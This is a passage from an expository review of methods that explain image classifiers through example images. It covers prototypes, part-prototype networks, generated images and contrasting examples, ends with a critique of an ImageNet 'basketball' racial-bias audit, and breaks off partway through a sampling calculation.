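Elgin uses the term "stage setting" for whatever helps a viewer find the exemplified features. An ornithologist can point to a robin's breast, or put the robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher to make the differences stand out. It also helps to choose an example in which the feature is prominent, or to make one, as the paint company does. On this account, the cow on the beach and the empty field are stage setting that works through contrast.

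Mann distinguishes between samples and exemplars. A sample is an example that people can easily misread because it comes with too little context. An exemplar is an example chosen or designed to make the relevant features plain. The difference is a matter of degree, and a real photograph can count as an exemplar if it is clear enough. Mann compares samples to cluttered photographs of birds and exemplars to field-guide drawings, which can leave out the clutter. An exemplar should also have a clear scope. For instance, if a skin-cancer classifier learned mostly from pictures of light skin, viewers of a "melanoma" exemplar may need to know that it doesn't necessarily represent what the classifier does with darker skin.

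A field guide's artist already knows which marks distinguish a robin, but someone assembling a gallery usually doesn't know which features the classifier uses. If that person cropped every photograph tightly around the cow, the gallery would be easier to interpret, but it would also be more misleading if the classifier relied on grass. Mann does require an exemplar to show features that the classifier uses. But that requirement is much harder to meet than clarity, and a viewer can't tell from a clear picture whether it has been met.

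### Photographs, heatmaps and generated images

Mann uses these ideas to assess three types of explanation and concludes that generated images are better suited to explaining a class than real examples or heatmaps.

Real examples, including the prototypes selected by Bien and Tibshirani's method and by MMD-critic, probably contain the features the classifier uses. They also contain many other features, and viewers have little to help them tell which ones the classifier uses, so Mann classes the examples as samples. Mann does credit both methods with making it relatively clear that their examples stand for typical members of the class. This is too generous if "the class" means the images the classifier assigns to it, because both methods can run on the data alone, without the classifier.

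Heatmaps give the viewer more context than example images alone, because their colours mark the influential regions. But each heatmap covers only one image, and because it marks regions and not features, it can't show that the classifier responds to the brightness or contrast of the whole picture. Some heatmap methods are also not sensitive enough to what the classifier does.

Mann discusses a partial exception called Anchors, which finds patches of an image that are enough to produce the same output with high probability across a range of images. The viewer then has to guess how closely a new image must match those patches.

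Mann prefers to use feature visualisation, which generates images that maximise the score for a class. These images leave out many of the accidental details of a photograph, so Mann considers them already close to exemplars. However, it is hard to decide how tightly to constrain them. With few constraints, the images are surreal and show several distorted birds at once. Stronger constraints make them look natural but bring back correlated features that may not affect the classification.

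The experimental evidence mostly goes against this ranking. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could predict the activation of a feature map, one component inside a network. Participants saw reference images that strongly activate the feature map, then chose which of two new images would also strongly activate it. They were right 82% of the time with generated reference images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural images. This advantage held for experts and lay people and across most layers of the network. It also held when participants saw only one reference image, and accuracy with a generated image then fell to 65%.

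So generated images do carry information, but less than real ones. The test concerned parts of a network, not whole classes, and its natural images strongly activated the part in question, unlike those in many galleries. Even so, removing the clutter seems to lose more information than Mann allows for.

The network also appears to process generated images differently from photographs, even when the generated images get a high score for their class. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, generated an image for each class of Inception-V1, a standard classifier, and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the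 similarity was roughly 0, so a generated cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such images can guarantee. Let f be the score for a class, and suppose a viewer knows the images with the highest and lowest scores, and also what those scores are. By always guessing the midpoint, the viewer is never wrong by more than

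(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no other method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction method and any network, there is another network with the same two images and the same two scores for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some image. The viewer can't be sure whether a new image will score closer to the higher or the lower of the two scores. A smaller error can be guaranteed for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one dimension.

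In the cow example, suppose cow shape and grass each add 1 to the score. If the threshold for "cow" is 1.5, the classifier needs both features; if it is 0.5, either one is enough. The highest-scoring image contains a cow and grass in both cases. From a generated image, we could therefore tell whether the classifier uses only cow shape or only grass, which we couldn't tell from the twelve photographs. But we couldn't tell whether it needs both features or either one is enough. We could find that out by testing it on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The theorem is about the worst case, and the images may reveal more about actual networks. Still, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always combining them with other methods, including real examples.

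### Can an example be clear enough?

Mann considers three objections to the idea that exemplars are achievable.

Classifiers may rely on features too alien for people to understand. The usual evidence is adversarial examples, in which pixel changes too small for a person to see give an image a completely different label. Mann replies that classifiers and people may differ less than these examples suggest. Some adversarial images also fool people who see them only briefly. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people correctly predicted a classifier's answers to adversarial images when they chose from a restricted list of labels. Other researchers have found units inside networks that respond to familiar things such as snow, houses and ovens.

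This shows that some of the features are intelligible, which may be enough for partial understanding. But choosing from a short list is a fairly easy test, since a faint resemblance to one of the options is sufficient. If a classifier uses some features people recognise and others they don't, its gallery could look just like that of a classifier that uses only the recognisable ones, and viewers would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

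Mann adds that if the features turned out to be unintelligible, probably no other explanation would work either. That seems too strong, because someone can learn that a classifier misses cows on beaches by running it on a few hundred beach photographs, without knowing which features it responds to.

Another worry is that the features are too abstract to appear in a picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep networks learn to disregard differences in size, pose, location and rotation. If so, the network's representation of a robin has no particular pose, but every picture of a robin shows one. Mann answers that a picture can exemplify "has a beak" while also showing the beak in some position, as long as the stage setting leads the viewer to ignore the position. An ornithologist teaching people to recognise robins also has to get them to ignore such details.

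A gallery has an advantage over a single picture because it can show varied examples of a class. If the beaks point left, right and towards the camera, and the classifier predicts "robin" each time, the viewer can see that no one direction is necessary. Like other evidence from labels, though, this doesn't show how confident the classifier is. It might be much less confident about one of the poses and still output "robin".

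The most serious objection for galleries is circularity. Choosing an image that makes the right features plain apparently requires already knowing which features those are. Mann answers by separating two uses of examples. A teacher uses them to pass on what somebody already understands, so the circularity does no harm. A researcher can also use them to learn something new, as long as the procedure that produces them is reliable. Mann's example of this second use is work by Cammarata and colleagues, who used feature visualisation, among other methods, to study each of the 10,000 neurons in a network without knowing beforehand what they responded to.

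The explanation then depends on the procedure, and feature visualisation did badly in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues. Probe images are a better way to avoid the circularity, because someone can choose the cow on the beach merely by suspecting that the classifier might use grass. But someone has to think of a feature before they can test it. If nobody thinks of the watermark in the corner of the cow photographs, nobody will try a cow without one.

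### Models that behave alike

The four cow rules are invented, but recent work on the Rashomon effect suggests that real training leaves no less freedom in which rule a classifier learns. In machine learning, the Rashomon effect means that many different models can perform about equally well on the same task.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the images. On CIFAR-10, the networks in each set had nearly the same accuracy, around 86%, but for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks gave different labels. That share makes the disagreement sound larger than it is, because an image counts even if only one of as many as 100 networks labels it differently.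 On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the share was typically below 20%.

The more important comparison here is between two networks that gave an image the same label. Apicella and colleagues computed a heatmap for each network and measured how many of the most relevant pixels the two heatmaps shared. The overlap was only partial, so the networks may have used different evidence to reach the same label. Apicella and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a difference in mechanism, and heatmaps are not a perfect guide to what a network uses.

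At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images got the same label from every network in the comparison. A gallery made from those images would be accurate for all the networks, so it couldn't reveal any difference between their rules. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes the principle that when models make similar predictions through different mechanisms, their explanations should show the difference. A gallery of images that all the networks label the same way doesn't meet that standard. Images that the networks label differently are more useful because, like the cow on the beach, they can reveal differences between the rules, and someone can find them by running several networks without first thinking of a feature to test.

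Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found a real case similar to the cows and the grass. They adapted six pretrained vision networks to predict how authentic people would judge AI-generated pictures to be. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well by tracking quality. Two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, apparently did this. Their predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, but at only 0.01 and 0.03 once the researchers removed the part that quality could explain. Another network, EfficientNetB3, started slightly lower, at 0.50, but kept a correlation of 0.20. This difference could not be seen from overall performance. Statistically removing the effect of quality revealed it, and so served the same purpose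 as a probe image.

Grad-CAM heatmaps from these different networks generally agreed only weakly, and heatmaps made by masking small patches of the picture mostly had close to zero agreement. Heatmaps from retrained versions of the same network were much more alike, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. But Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only a small final part of the network and left the rest fixed, so some of that similarity came from the parts the versions shared. The networks also predicted ratings instead of classes, and none of the explanations were galleries.

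The closest evidence about examples comes from ProtoPNet, whose decision rule adds up weighted similarities to stored patches of training images. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, kept the patches fixed and asked which other weights w would do almost as well as the best ones, w*. Near the best weights, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

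where H measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction. All the weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the curve is shallow. Within it, one patch can lose all its weight while others make up for it. In one bird classifier, removing a patch roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different, with similar performance.

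Donnelly and colleagues also tried this on a skin lesion classifier that used 21 patches. They removed nine that missed the lesion or duplicated others, leaving 12, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The two sets of patches would give people different ideas of how a computer recognises these lesions, and each idea would be right for one of two classifiers that perform about equally well. However, the method identified another suspicious-looking patch as necessary, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

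## How can example images be made to show which feature matters?

A viewer can't tell from twelve photographs of cows on grass whether a classifier responds to the cow, the grass or both. Researchers have tried to narrow this down by showing parts of images, marking matching regions in two images, pairing images that have different predicted classes, and generating images that exaggerate whatever the classifier responds to. Each method rules out some explanations that would be consistent with ordinary example images alone, but it also adds a step between the classifier and the viewer that can go wrong.

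### Networks that compare parts

ProtoPNet, the patch-comparing network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a photograph of a bird as follows:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which are the embedding of one patch of the photograph.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 10 stored patches for each class, or 2,000 patches for the 200 species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. If d is the distance between two embeddings, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
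3. For each stored patch, only the highest of the 49 similarities counts.
4. ProtoPNet multiplies these similarities by a weight for each class and adds them up. The class with the highest total is the predicted class.

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored patch showing the head of that species, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored patch showing a wing. The viewer sees each stored patch beside the region it matched.

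For most of training, a stored patch is only a list of numbers. The training procedure rewards the network when each image has a cell close to some patch of its own class and all its cells are far from the patches of other classes. It then replaces each list with the embedding of the nearest real patch from a training image of the same class, so that the patch can be shown to a person. Finally, it readjusts the weights so that patches from other classes count for very little. Otherwise the network could classify a bird as a robin largely because it doesn't look like a wren, which is harder to follow.

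The design had little effect on accuracy. On cropped bird photographs, six versions of ProtoPNet had accuracies between 76.1% and 80.2%. Compared with the same networks without the comparison step, two versions were more accurate, and the largest drop was 3.5 percentage points.

Unlike a plain gallery, the matched patches point to a part of the image. They are also directly tied to the output, because the network adds up the similarities to produce it. The exact location is less certain. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, point out that each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the box drawn around the match. They tried tracing the similarity back to individual pixels. This gave sharper regions, but for a red-breasted merganser it highlighted the beak when the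 stored patch showed the back of the head.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even a well-placed patch has a colour, a shape and a texture, and any of them could have produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stored patch from a white pelican. The network might be matching the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

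To find out, they alter the new image in one respect at a time. They shift its hue, reduce its saturation or contrast, bend its outlines with a wave pattern, or smooth away its fine texture. If g is the similarity before the change and ĝ is the similarity after it, the importance of that property for that image is g − ĝ. To describe the stored patch in general, they average over the training images, giving each one the weight g:

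Σ (g − ĝ) g / Σ g

Suppose that shifting the hue lowers the similarity from 6 to 2 in one image, and from 0.5 to 0.4 in another that doesn't contain the part. The plain average of the two drops is 2.05, which understates how much hue matters when the part is present. Weighting each drop by the image's original similarity gives an average of 3.7.

The method can correct a viewer's wrong guess about which feature matters. For example, one stored patch, from a spotted catbird, is green, so a viewer would probably expect it to match other green things. The network matched it to a patch of a different colour, and the scores showed that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, not hue.

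This comes closer than a box to identifying the feature, but somebody has to choose which properties to test. The alterations can also produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, such as a purple bird. Similarity might then fall because the picture is strange rather than because its colour mattered.

### Does the network's similarity match ours?

Matched patches explain a prediction only if the viewer can tell why they count as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to people, and low scores to patches that look alike.

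One experiment added noise too faint to see to correctly classified bird photographs, designed to make a stored patch match a different part of the photograph. In one photograph, a stored head had matched the bird's head. With the noise, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, and the predicted class was still correct. The attack succeeded on at least one of the five best-matching patches in 99.5% of the photographs tested for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Noise like this doesn't arise by accident, so we may learn little from the experiment about ordinary photographs.

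Their other experiment is more worrying because it tests a problem that could easily arise in practice. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as if the pictures had come from different sources. The resulting networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test images with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the originals, so they had evidently learned to use the compression as a shortcut. The explanations still showed heads matched with heads, which would lead a viewer to think the networks were relying on the bird's markings. A box works well for pointing to a shortcut in one corner of the image, but compression affects the whole image, including whatever is inside the box.

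Randomly compressing half of the images during training mostly solved this, bringing accuracy on the originals to between 76% and 78%. But someone would only think to do this if they already suspected the compression. Nauta and colleagues' test might have given a hint, since smoothing an image also removes some compression artefacts, but it would have counted them as "texture".

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured the mismatch by asking ordinary viewers, 50 for each test, to rate how similar the matched patches looked. The rank correlation between their ratings and ProtoPNet's similarities was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (p = 0.12), neither statistically significant. These p-values correspond to about ten data points, in which case the test could have detected only a strong relationship. The study therefore found no evidence that people and ProtoPNet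 agree, but it didn't show that they disagree. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges stored patches in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06.

The participants also picked the correct class from four candidates, seeing only the matched patches for each. When ProtoPNet had classified the image correctly, participants were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the patches carry some information. But when they saw one prediction at a time, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones.

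*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this design is unfair to ProtoPNet because HIVE hides the similarity scores, which ProtoPNet's decision depends on, and asks for fine-grained ratings that people give unreliably. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the display because pilot participants found the full version too complex. The objection has some force for the choice among four classes, where the scores would have helped. It is weaker for the similarity ratings, since participants who could see the network's scores might have copied them.

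Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested something easier, a "Guess who?" game in which 15 people saw the stored patches and named the class from a list of ten everyday categories. Players were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, whose patches don't belong to particular classes. However, only 27% of ProtoPNet's patches and 20% of ProtoTree's got a perfect score for usefulness. Players could still do well because one good patch can be enough to identify the class. Two of the ten patches for "snowmobile" showed the whole vehicle, three showed background and three showed parts of the skis. A player can name the class from the vehicle without knowing how much the background contributes to the classifier's decision.

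Repetition is a common complaint. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) still described the patches in such networks as usually repetitive, and proposed finding more distinct ones by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models. But repetition isn't always a fault. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on pictures of simple solids in which each class had two shapes that no other class had. Both stored patches for a class showed the same shape. They described the class poorly, but one shape was enough to recognise it, so they may have described the decision rule correctly. A method that required varied patches would have shown a shape that the network didn't need.

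### Part prototypes for existing classifiers

ProtoPNet can only explain its own predictions. Anyone who wanted to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it with a new network, which might follow a different rule. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025; published by the AAAI conference in 2026) gets part prototypes from a trained classifier without changing its predictions.

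The last layers of many image classifiers hold a grid of locations, each with values for D channels. The classifier averages each channel over the grid, then takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Showing the five training images that activate a channel most is a poor way to explain it in an ordinary network, because most features are spread across many channels and the five images seem unrelated.

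EPIC multiplies the D values at each location by a matrix U, and multiplies the final weights A by its inverse. These cancel out:

A U⁻¹ · average(U Z) = A · average(Z)

where Z is the original grid. EPIC then adjusts U to increase what Borycki and colleagues call purity. At the location where a channel is most active, its purity is its own value divided by the length of the whole list of values there. A purity of 1 means that every other channel is zero at that location. Training starts with the 100 most activating images for each channel and gradually narrows them down to five.

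Suppose a network has two channels, and their values are 3 and 4 at an image's only location. The second channel has a purity of 4/5, or 0.8. If a class gives each channel a weight of 1, its score is 7. EPIC could rotate the values to 0 and 5, which raises the purity to 1. It would also change the weights to 0.2 and 1.4, so the score would stay at 7.

But the explanation has changed, because one channel now contributes the whole score, whereas the two channels originally contributed 3 and 4. Any invertible matrix would have preserved the score, so the classifier's predictions don't determine how to divide its evidence among channels. EPIC chooses a division based on purity, which measures whether one channel dominates a location. Even when purity is high, the five images may not share a feature a person could name, or they may share more than one.

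To explain a prediction, EPIC picks the channels that contribute most to the predicted class. For each channel, it marks the active region in the query image and in the channel's five training images. Seeing five examples of a part should help people work out what it is, since the bird's pose and background vary between them. But if all five show a blue wing, people still can't tell whether the colour or the shape matters, just as with a single patch.

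Borycki and colleagues tested the explanations on 60 people for each of two collections, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. In one test, participants saw the explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and chose which belonged to the predicted class. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on the birds, where guessing would give 50%. In another, they judged whether the classifier was right. On ImageNet they recognised 63.7% of the correct predictions and 44.7% of the incorrect ones. On the birds they recognised only 29.4% of the incorrect predictions. As in HIVE four years earlier, people tended to accept wrong answers that came with matching parts.

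EPIC needs a collection of images to search, which may be unavailable, such as when the training data are medical records. In May 2026, the same group's *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with an image generator. It uses the same kind of matrix, restricted to rotations and reflections, and learns a prompt for each channel. Each prompt starts as the name of the class that activates the channel most purely. ProDG then alternates between adjusting the matrix and the numerical form of the prompt to increase the purity of the generated images. Other terms in its objective keep the prompt close to the original class name and make the images differ from each other.

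Using a generator can make it unclear why a feature appears in an image. If a prompt that started as "tortoise" produces a tortoise on dry earth, the earth may activate the channel, or the generator may tend to put tortoises on dry earth. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's biases affect the images and that specialised subjects would need a specialised generator.

ProDG reports that people chose the right explanation 73% of the time on ImageNet, and compares this with 57% for EPIC. But the tasks were different. EPIC's participants chose between the two classes the classifier found most likely, while ProDG's chose between prototypes that started from strongly activated classes and ones that started from random classes. It's much easier to reject a toaster as an explanation for a tortoise than to reject a turtle. ProDG's participants also saw only three images from each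 collection. When people compared the methods directly, ProDG had an average rank of 1.85 out of three, against 2.20 for EPIC, which suggests a mild preference for ProDG.

### Marking the regions that match

One can also keep the whole nearest-neighbour image as the example and draw boxes on it. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) first use a heatmap method to find the most important cell in the query. They then search the query's 50 nearest neighbours for the cell with the most similar embedding, considering only cells at least a fifth as important as the most important cell in their own image. The viewer sees the query and the chosen neighbour, each with a box.

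One example is a zebra that a classifier labelled "fence". A version of the method that works with irregular regions drew boxes connecting the blue background and the grass to similar areas in training pictures of fences. Without the boxes, a viewer might have assumed that the classifier chose "fence" because the zebra's stripes looked like fence posts.

The boxes can show which region of the query matches which region of the neighbour, but not whether the classifier used the region's colour, shape or texture, and they depend on a heatmap that might be wrong. Kenny and colleagues also say the classifier learned the feature from the neighbour's region. They haven't shown this for the particular neighbour on display, but they did show that such regions matter collectively. When they covered these regions in all the training images of birds and trained the network further, test accuracy fell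 to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% after covering random regions. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 65.7% and 68.4%.

Kenny and colleagues tested the boxes on 163 people. Each participant saw 24 misclassified images, plus 8 correctly classified ones as attention checks, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each image's label was correct. One group saw boxes on 12 of the misclassified images, and the other group saw them on the remaining 12.

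The first significant result is that set B with boxes got an average rating of 1.93, while set A with boxes got 1.77. Both sets had boxes, so this comparison can't show what effect the boxes have, and set B got higher ratings in general. The researchers afterwards picked out the misclassified images with an average rating above 2, meaning that people found the label at least somewhat acceptable. Set B had four of these, which averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value was 0.036 on a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.07 on the usual two-tailed test. A difference of a fifth of a point on four images chosen after the fact is very weak evidence.

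It is also unclear whether the effect would be good. Kenny and colleagues give the example of a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier labelled "lemon". The boxes show that it was responding to the lemons, and people then find the label more reasonable. The researchers regard this as better calibration, since the picture does contain lemons. But the participants rated a wrong label as more correct, and someone could understand why the classifier said "lemon" and still give the label a 1. The researchers did not ask participants what they had learned about the decision rule.

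Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, use important regions to choose the examples and then show the examples unmarked. For each class, they find the regions that matter most to the classifier across 1,000 training images and keep up to seven of them as masks, M. They also make an average picture of the class, P, by taking the median value of each pixel. Each candidate image N then gets the score

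ρ Σ ‖M ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where ⊙ means that only the pixels inside the mask count and ρ is a constant. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation. The query doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only because it determines the predicted class and the candidates, so the method is closer to choosing a small gallery than to finding neighbours.

Ford and Keane recruited 98 people who saw handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, chosen so that participants would be unfamiliar with it. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw the three images chosen by the new method, and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours:

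| | New method | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Accurate judgments | 70% | 65% |
| Seconds per item | 12.9 | 15.7 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations or how much they trusted the system. This study is better evidence than the study of boxes, because the comparison was planned and people became more sceptical only of the wrong predictions. The likely reason is that a nearest neighbour resembles the query, which makes a mistake look justified. If the classifier labels a badly written 6 as a 4, the closest 4 is probably badly written too, whereas three typical 4s make the mismatch obvious.

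But spotting a mistake is different from understanding it, and the new method leaves out the badly written 4, which may be a better clue to why the classifier went wrong. Its examples are also more uniform than the class, so viewers might think the classifier accepts only neat digits. And the method relies on the digits being centred, so that their average is meaningful. The pixel-by-pixel median of a thousand robins in different poses and places would be a blur.

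### Contrasting examples

An image from another predicted class, such as the horse on grass, can rule out explanations that fit all the matching images. Ford and Keane cite earlier research on case-based reasoning, which found that examples near the boundary between classes are often more informative than those closest to the case being explained.

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2019) introduced ABELE, which generates examples on both sides of the boundary. ABELE first encodes the query with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. It produces many similar codes, turns them back into images and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a small decision tree that predicts the classifier's output from the codes. Images that follow the tree's rule for the query's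 class are called exemplars, and images that fall under a rule for another class are called counter-exemplars. Comparing the exemplars with the query shows which areas can vary without changing the class.

Since all these images are variations on the query, they should differ from it in fewer ways than another photograph would, which removes some of the doubt about why the class changed. But a small change in the code can alter several visible features together, such as the colour and the border of a mole, and the viewer then can't tell which one mattered. The autoencoder can also vary only the features it can reproduce. If it blurs fine texture, the exemplars and counter-exemplars will have the same texture even if the classifier depends on it.

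Metta, Beretta and colleagues applied ABELE to a classifier of skin lesions in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis through explainable deep learning* (2023). They surveyed medical experts, beginners and people without training, and found that the explanations increased trust and confidence in the classifier, but this doesn't show that anyone understood it better. In the tests of ProtoPNet and EPIC, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. In medicine, more trust in a wrong diagnosis would be harmful.

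*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) finds contrasting examples among real training images. It starts from estimates of how each training image influenced the prediction, then sorts the influential images by whether they support or oppose it and whether they do so directly or by contrast. The dogs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would be support by contrast. AIDE shows different combinations of these four types depending on whether the user wants to interpret a correct prediction, investigate a wrong one or clarify an ambiguous one, and it avoids showing near-duplicates.

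These labels make influential images less confusing by showing whether each one supported or opposed the prediction, but they don't identify the feature responsible. A photograph of a redstart might oppose "robin" because of its wings, its posture or the wall it sits on. AIDE also relies on influence estimates, which may not be accurate for deep networks.

The smaller the difference between two images, the fewer features could have changed the class, so a minimal change is the best evidence about the decision rule. But it may be hard to see or make sense of. Ford and Keane describe a study by Delaney and colleagues in which people edited misclassified images to explain the mistakes. The participants often made larger changes than the minimal ones that many methods aim for, and moved the image closer to a typical member of a class. A series of small steps from one class to the other, with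 the classifier's score next to each image, might show which features matter and still be easy to understand.

### Generated images

Activation maximisation, the method behind feature visualisation, starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most raises a class's score. Unlike the twelve photographs of cows, the resulting image can indicate whether the classifier responds to grass.

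To keep the image recognisable, researchers usually maximise

s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the score of image x for the class, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. This is the kind of constraint that, as Mann noted, can bring back correlated features.

Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for a cow's shape and none for grass. Cows are often photographed on grass, so the penalty is 1 for a cow on grass and 4 for a cow on a blank background. Both images score 3, so the method selects the one with grass whenever λ is above zero, even though grass doesn't affect the score. Now suppose the classifier also gives half a point for sand, and the penalty for a cow on a beach is 6. The beach image has the highest score, 3.5, but the method selects it only if λ is below 0.1. The penalty can therefore lead the method to select images that include features the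 classifier doesn't use, or leave out features that raise the score.

In ProDG's experiments, images became less coherent when the objective lacked the term that keeps prompts close to class names, and they drifted away from what the channel responds to when it lacked the purity term.

DEXTER, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), searches for a text prompt instead of an arrangement of pixels. A diffusion model generates realistic images from the prompt, and DEXTER adjusts the prompt so that the images score higher for the chosen class. A language model then writes a report on the patterns and possible biases that the images reveal. The method needs no training data. Carnemolla and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and three datasets used to study bias, and report that it explained whole classes better than earlier methods.

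The written report describes what the images have in common, which all the other methods leave the viewer to work out. It might state that pictures of the class tend to show water in the background. But the water could come from the classifier, from the diffusion model's tendency to draw that bird near water, or from the language model's associations with the bird. Generating the same bird without water and comparing the classifier's scores would help separate these possibilities. Searching through text also favours features people have words for. Compression artefacts like those in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment are hard to request in a prompt, and a diffusion model may never produce them.

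## Can example images expose a hidden bias, and how many does it take?

Example images can make someone suspect a bias that nobody had thought to test for. But a small gallery can easily miss a pattern, or show an imbalance that arose by chance, so a suspicion needs checking on more images. A 2017 audit of the ImageNet class "basketball" started with a suspicion raised by example images and then checked it, though only briefly.

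### The basketball audit

Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse describe the audit in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. The classifier was ResNet-101, a standard deep network, and they chose "basketball" because people often appear in its pictures. They selected prototypes and criticisms by the number of adversarial steps needed to change the classifier's answer. Then they counted the images with at least one Black person and those with at least one white person:

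| | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because some images include both Black and white people. The training images were almost balanced between the two groups. But most of the images whose "basketball" classification was hardest to change included Black people, and nearly all of those whose classification was easiest to change included white people. Stock and Cisse took this as a sign that the classifier had learned a biased representation of the class.

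Other explanations would fit the same counts. For example, if the collection's pictures of professional games had more Black players and clearer views of the ball and jerseys than its pictures of school games, a classifier that responded only to balls and jerseys would produce a similar imbalance. The gallery suggested that the classifier might be responding to race, but it couldn't rule out a response to something else that varied with race.

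To test the hypothesis, they collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main apparent difference was the people's skin colour. The classifier labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. This is much better evidence, because a jersey that appears in both photographs can't explain why the labels differ. But they picked the pairs by hand, and they don't report how many they tried or whether they chose them before seeing the predictions. With enough searching, someone could probably find a few such pairs even for an unbiased classifier. The photographs in each pair also showed different people in different places, so the ball might have been larger in one or the background more like a court. The pairs make the bias more plausible, but they don't show how often skin colour changes the label.

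Stock and Cisse also ranked the regions of one basketball picture by importance. In the text, they name the jersey and the player's skin colour as the most important regions, but in the caption they name the writing on the jersey and then the ball. Even if the two accounts matched, one picture wouldn't be enough to establish whether the classifier is biased.

A balanced class can still produce a racial bias. The suggested reason here is that Black people were more common in "basketball" than in the other classes. Suppose a Black person appears in 53% of the basketball pictures but only 5% of the others, and a white person appears in 55% and 40%. Seeing a Black person then multiplies the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or about 11, while seeing a white person multiplies them by only about 1.4. An audit has to count people in the other classes too, because counts from one class would miss this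 difference.

In the same audit, Stock and Cisse found two other odd patterns, for which they give no counts. The classifier often labeled street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light", and very often labeled pictures of Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball". Like the empty field in the cow example, the street lamps show that the mistake happens, but more probe images, such as lamps at dusk, would be needed to tell whether the sky or the shape of the lamp causes it.

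Stock and Cisse say they focused on race because people can easily spot it, and they expect the classifier to have many other biases. A viewer who wasn't thinking about race might have noticed only that the prototypes showed basketball.

### How many images it takes

Suppose that a share p of the images in a large class has some pattern, such as a watermark. If someone draws n images at random, the chance that none of them has it is

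(1 − p)ⁿ

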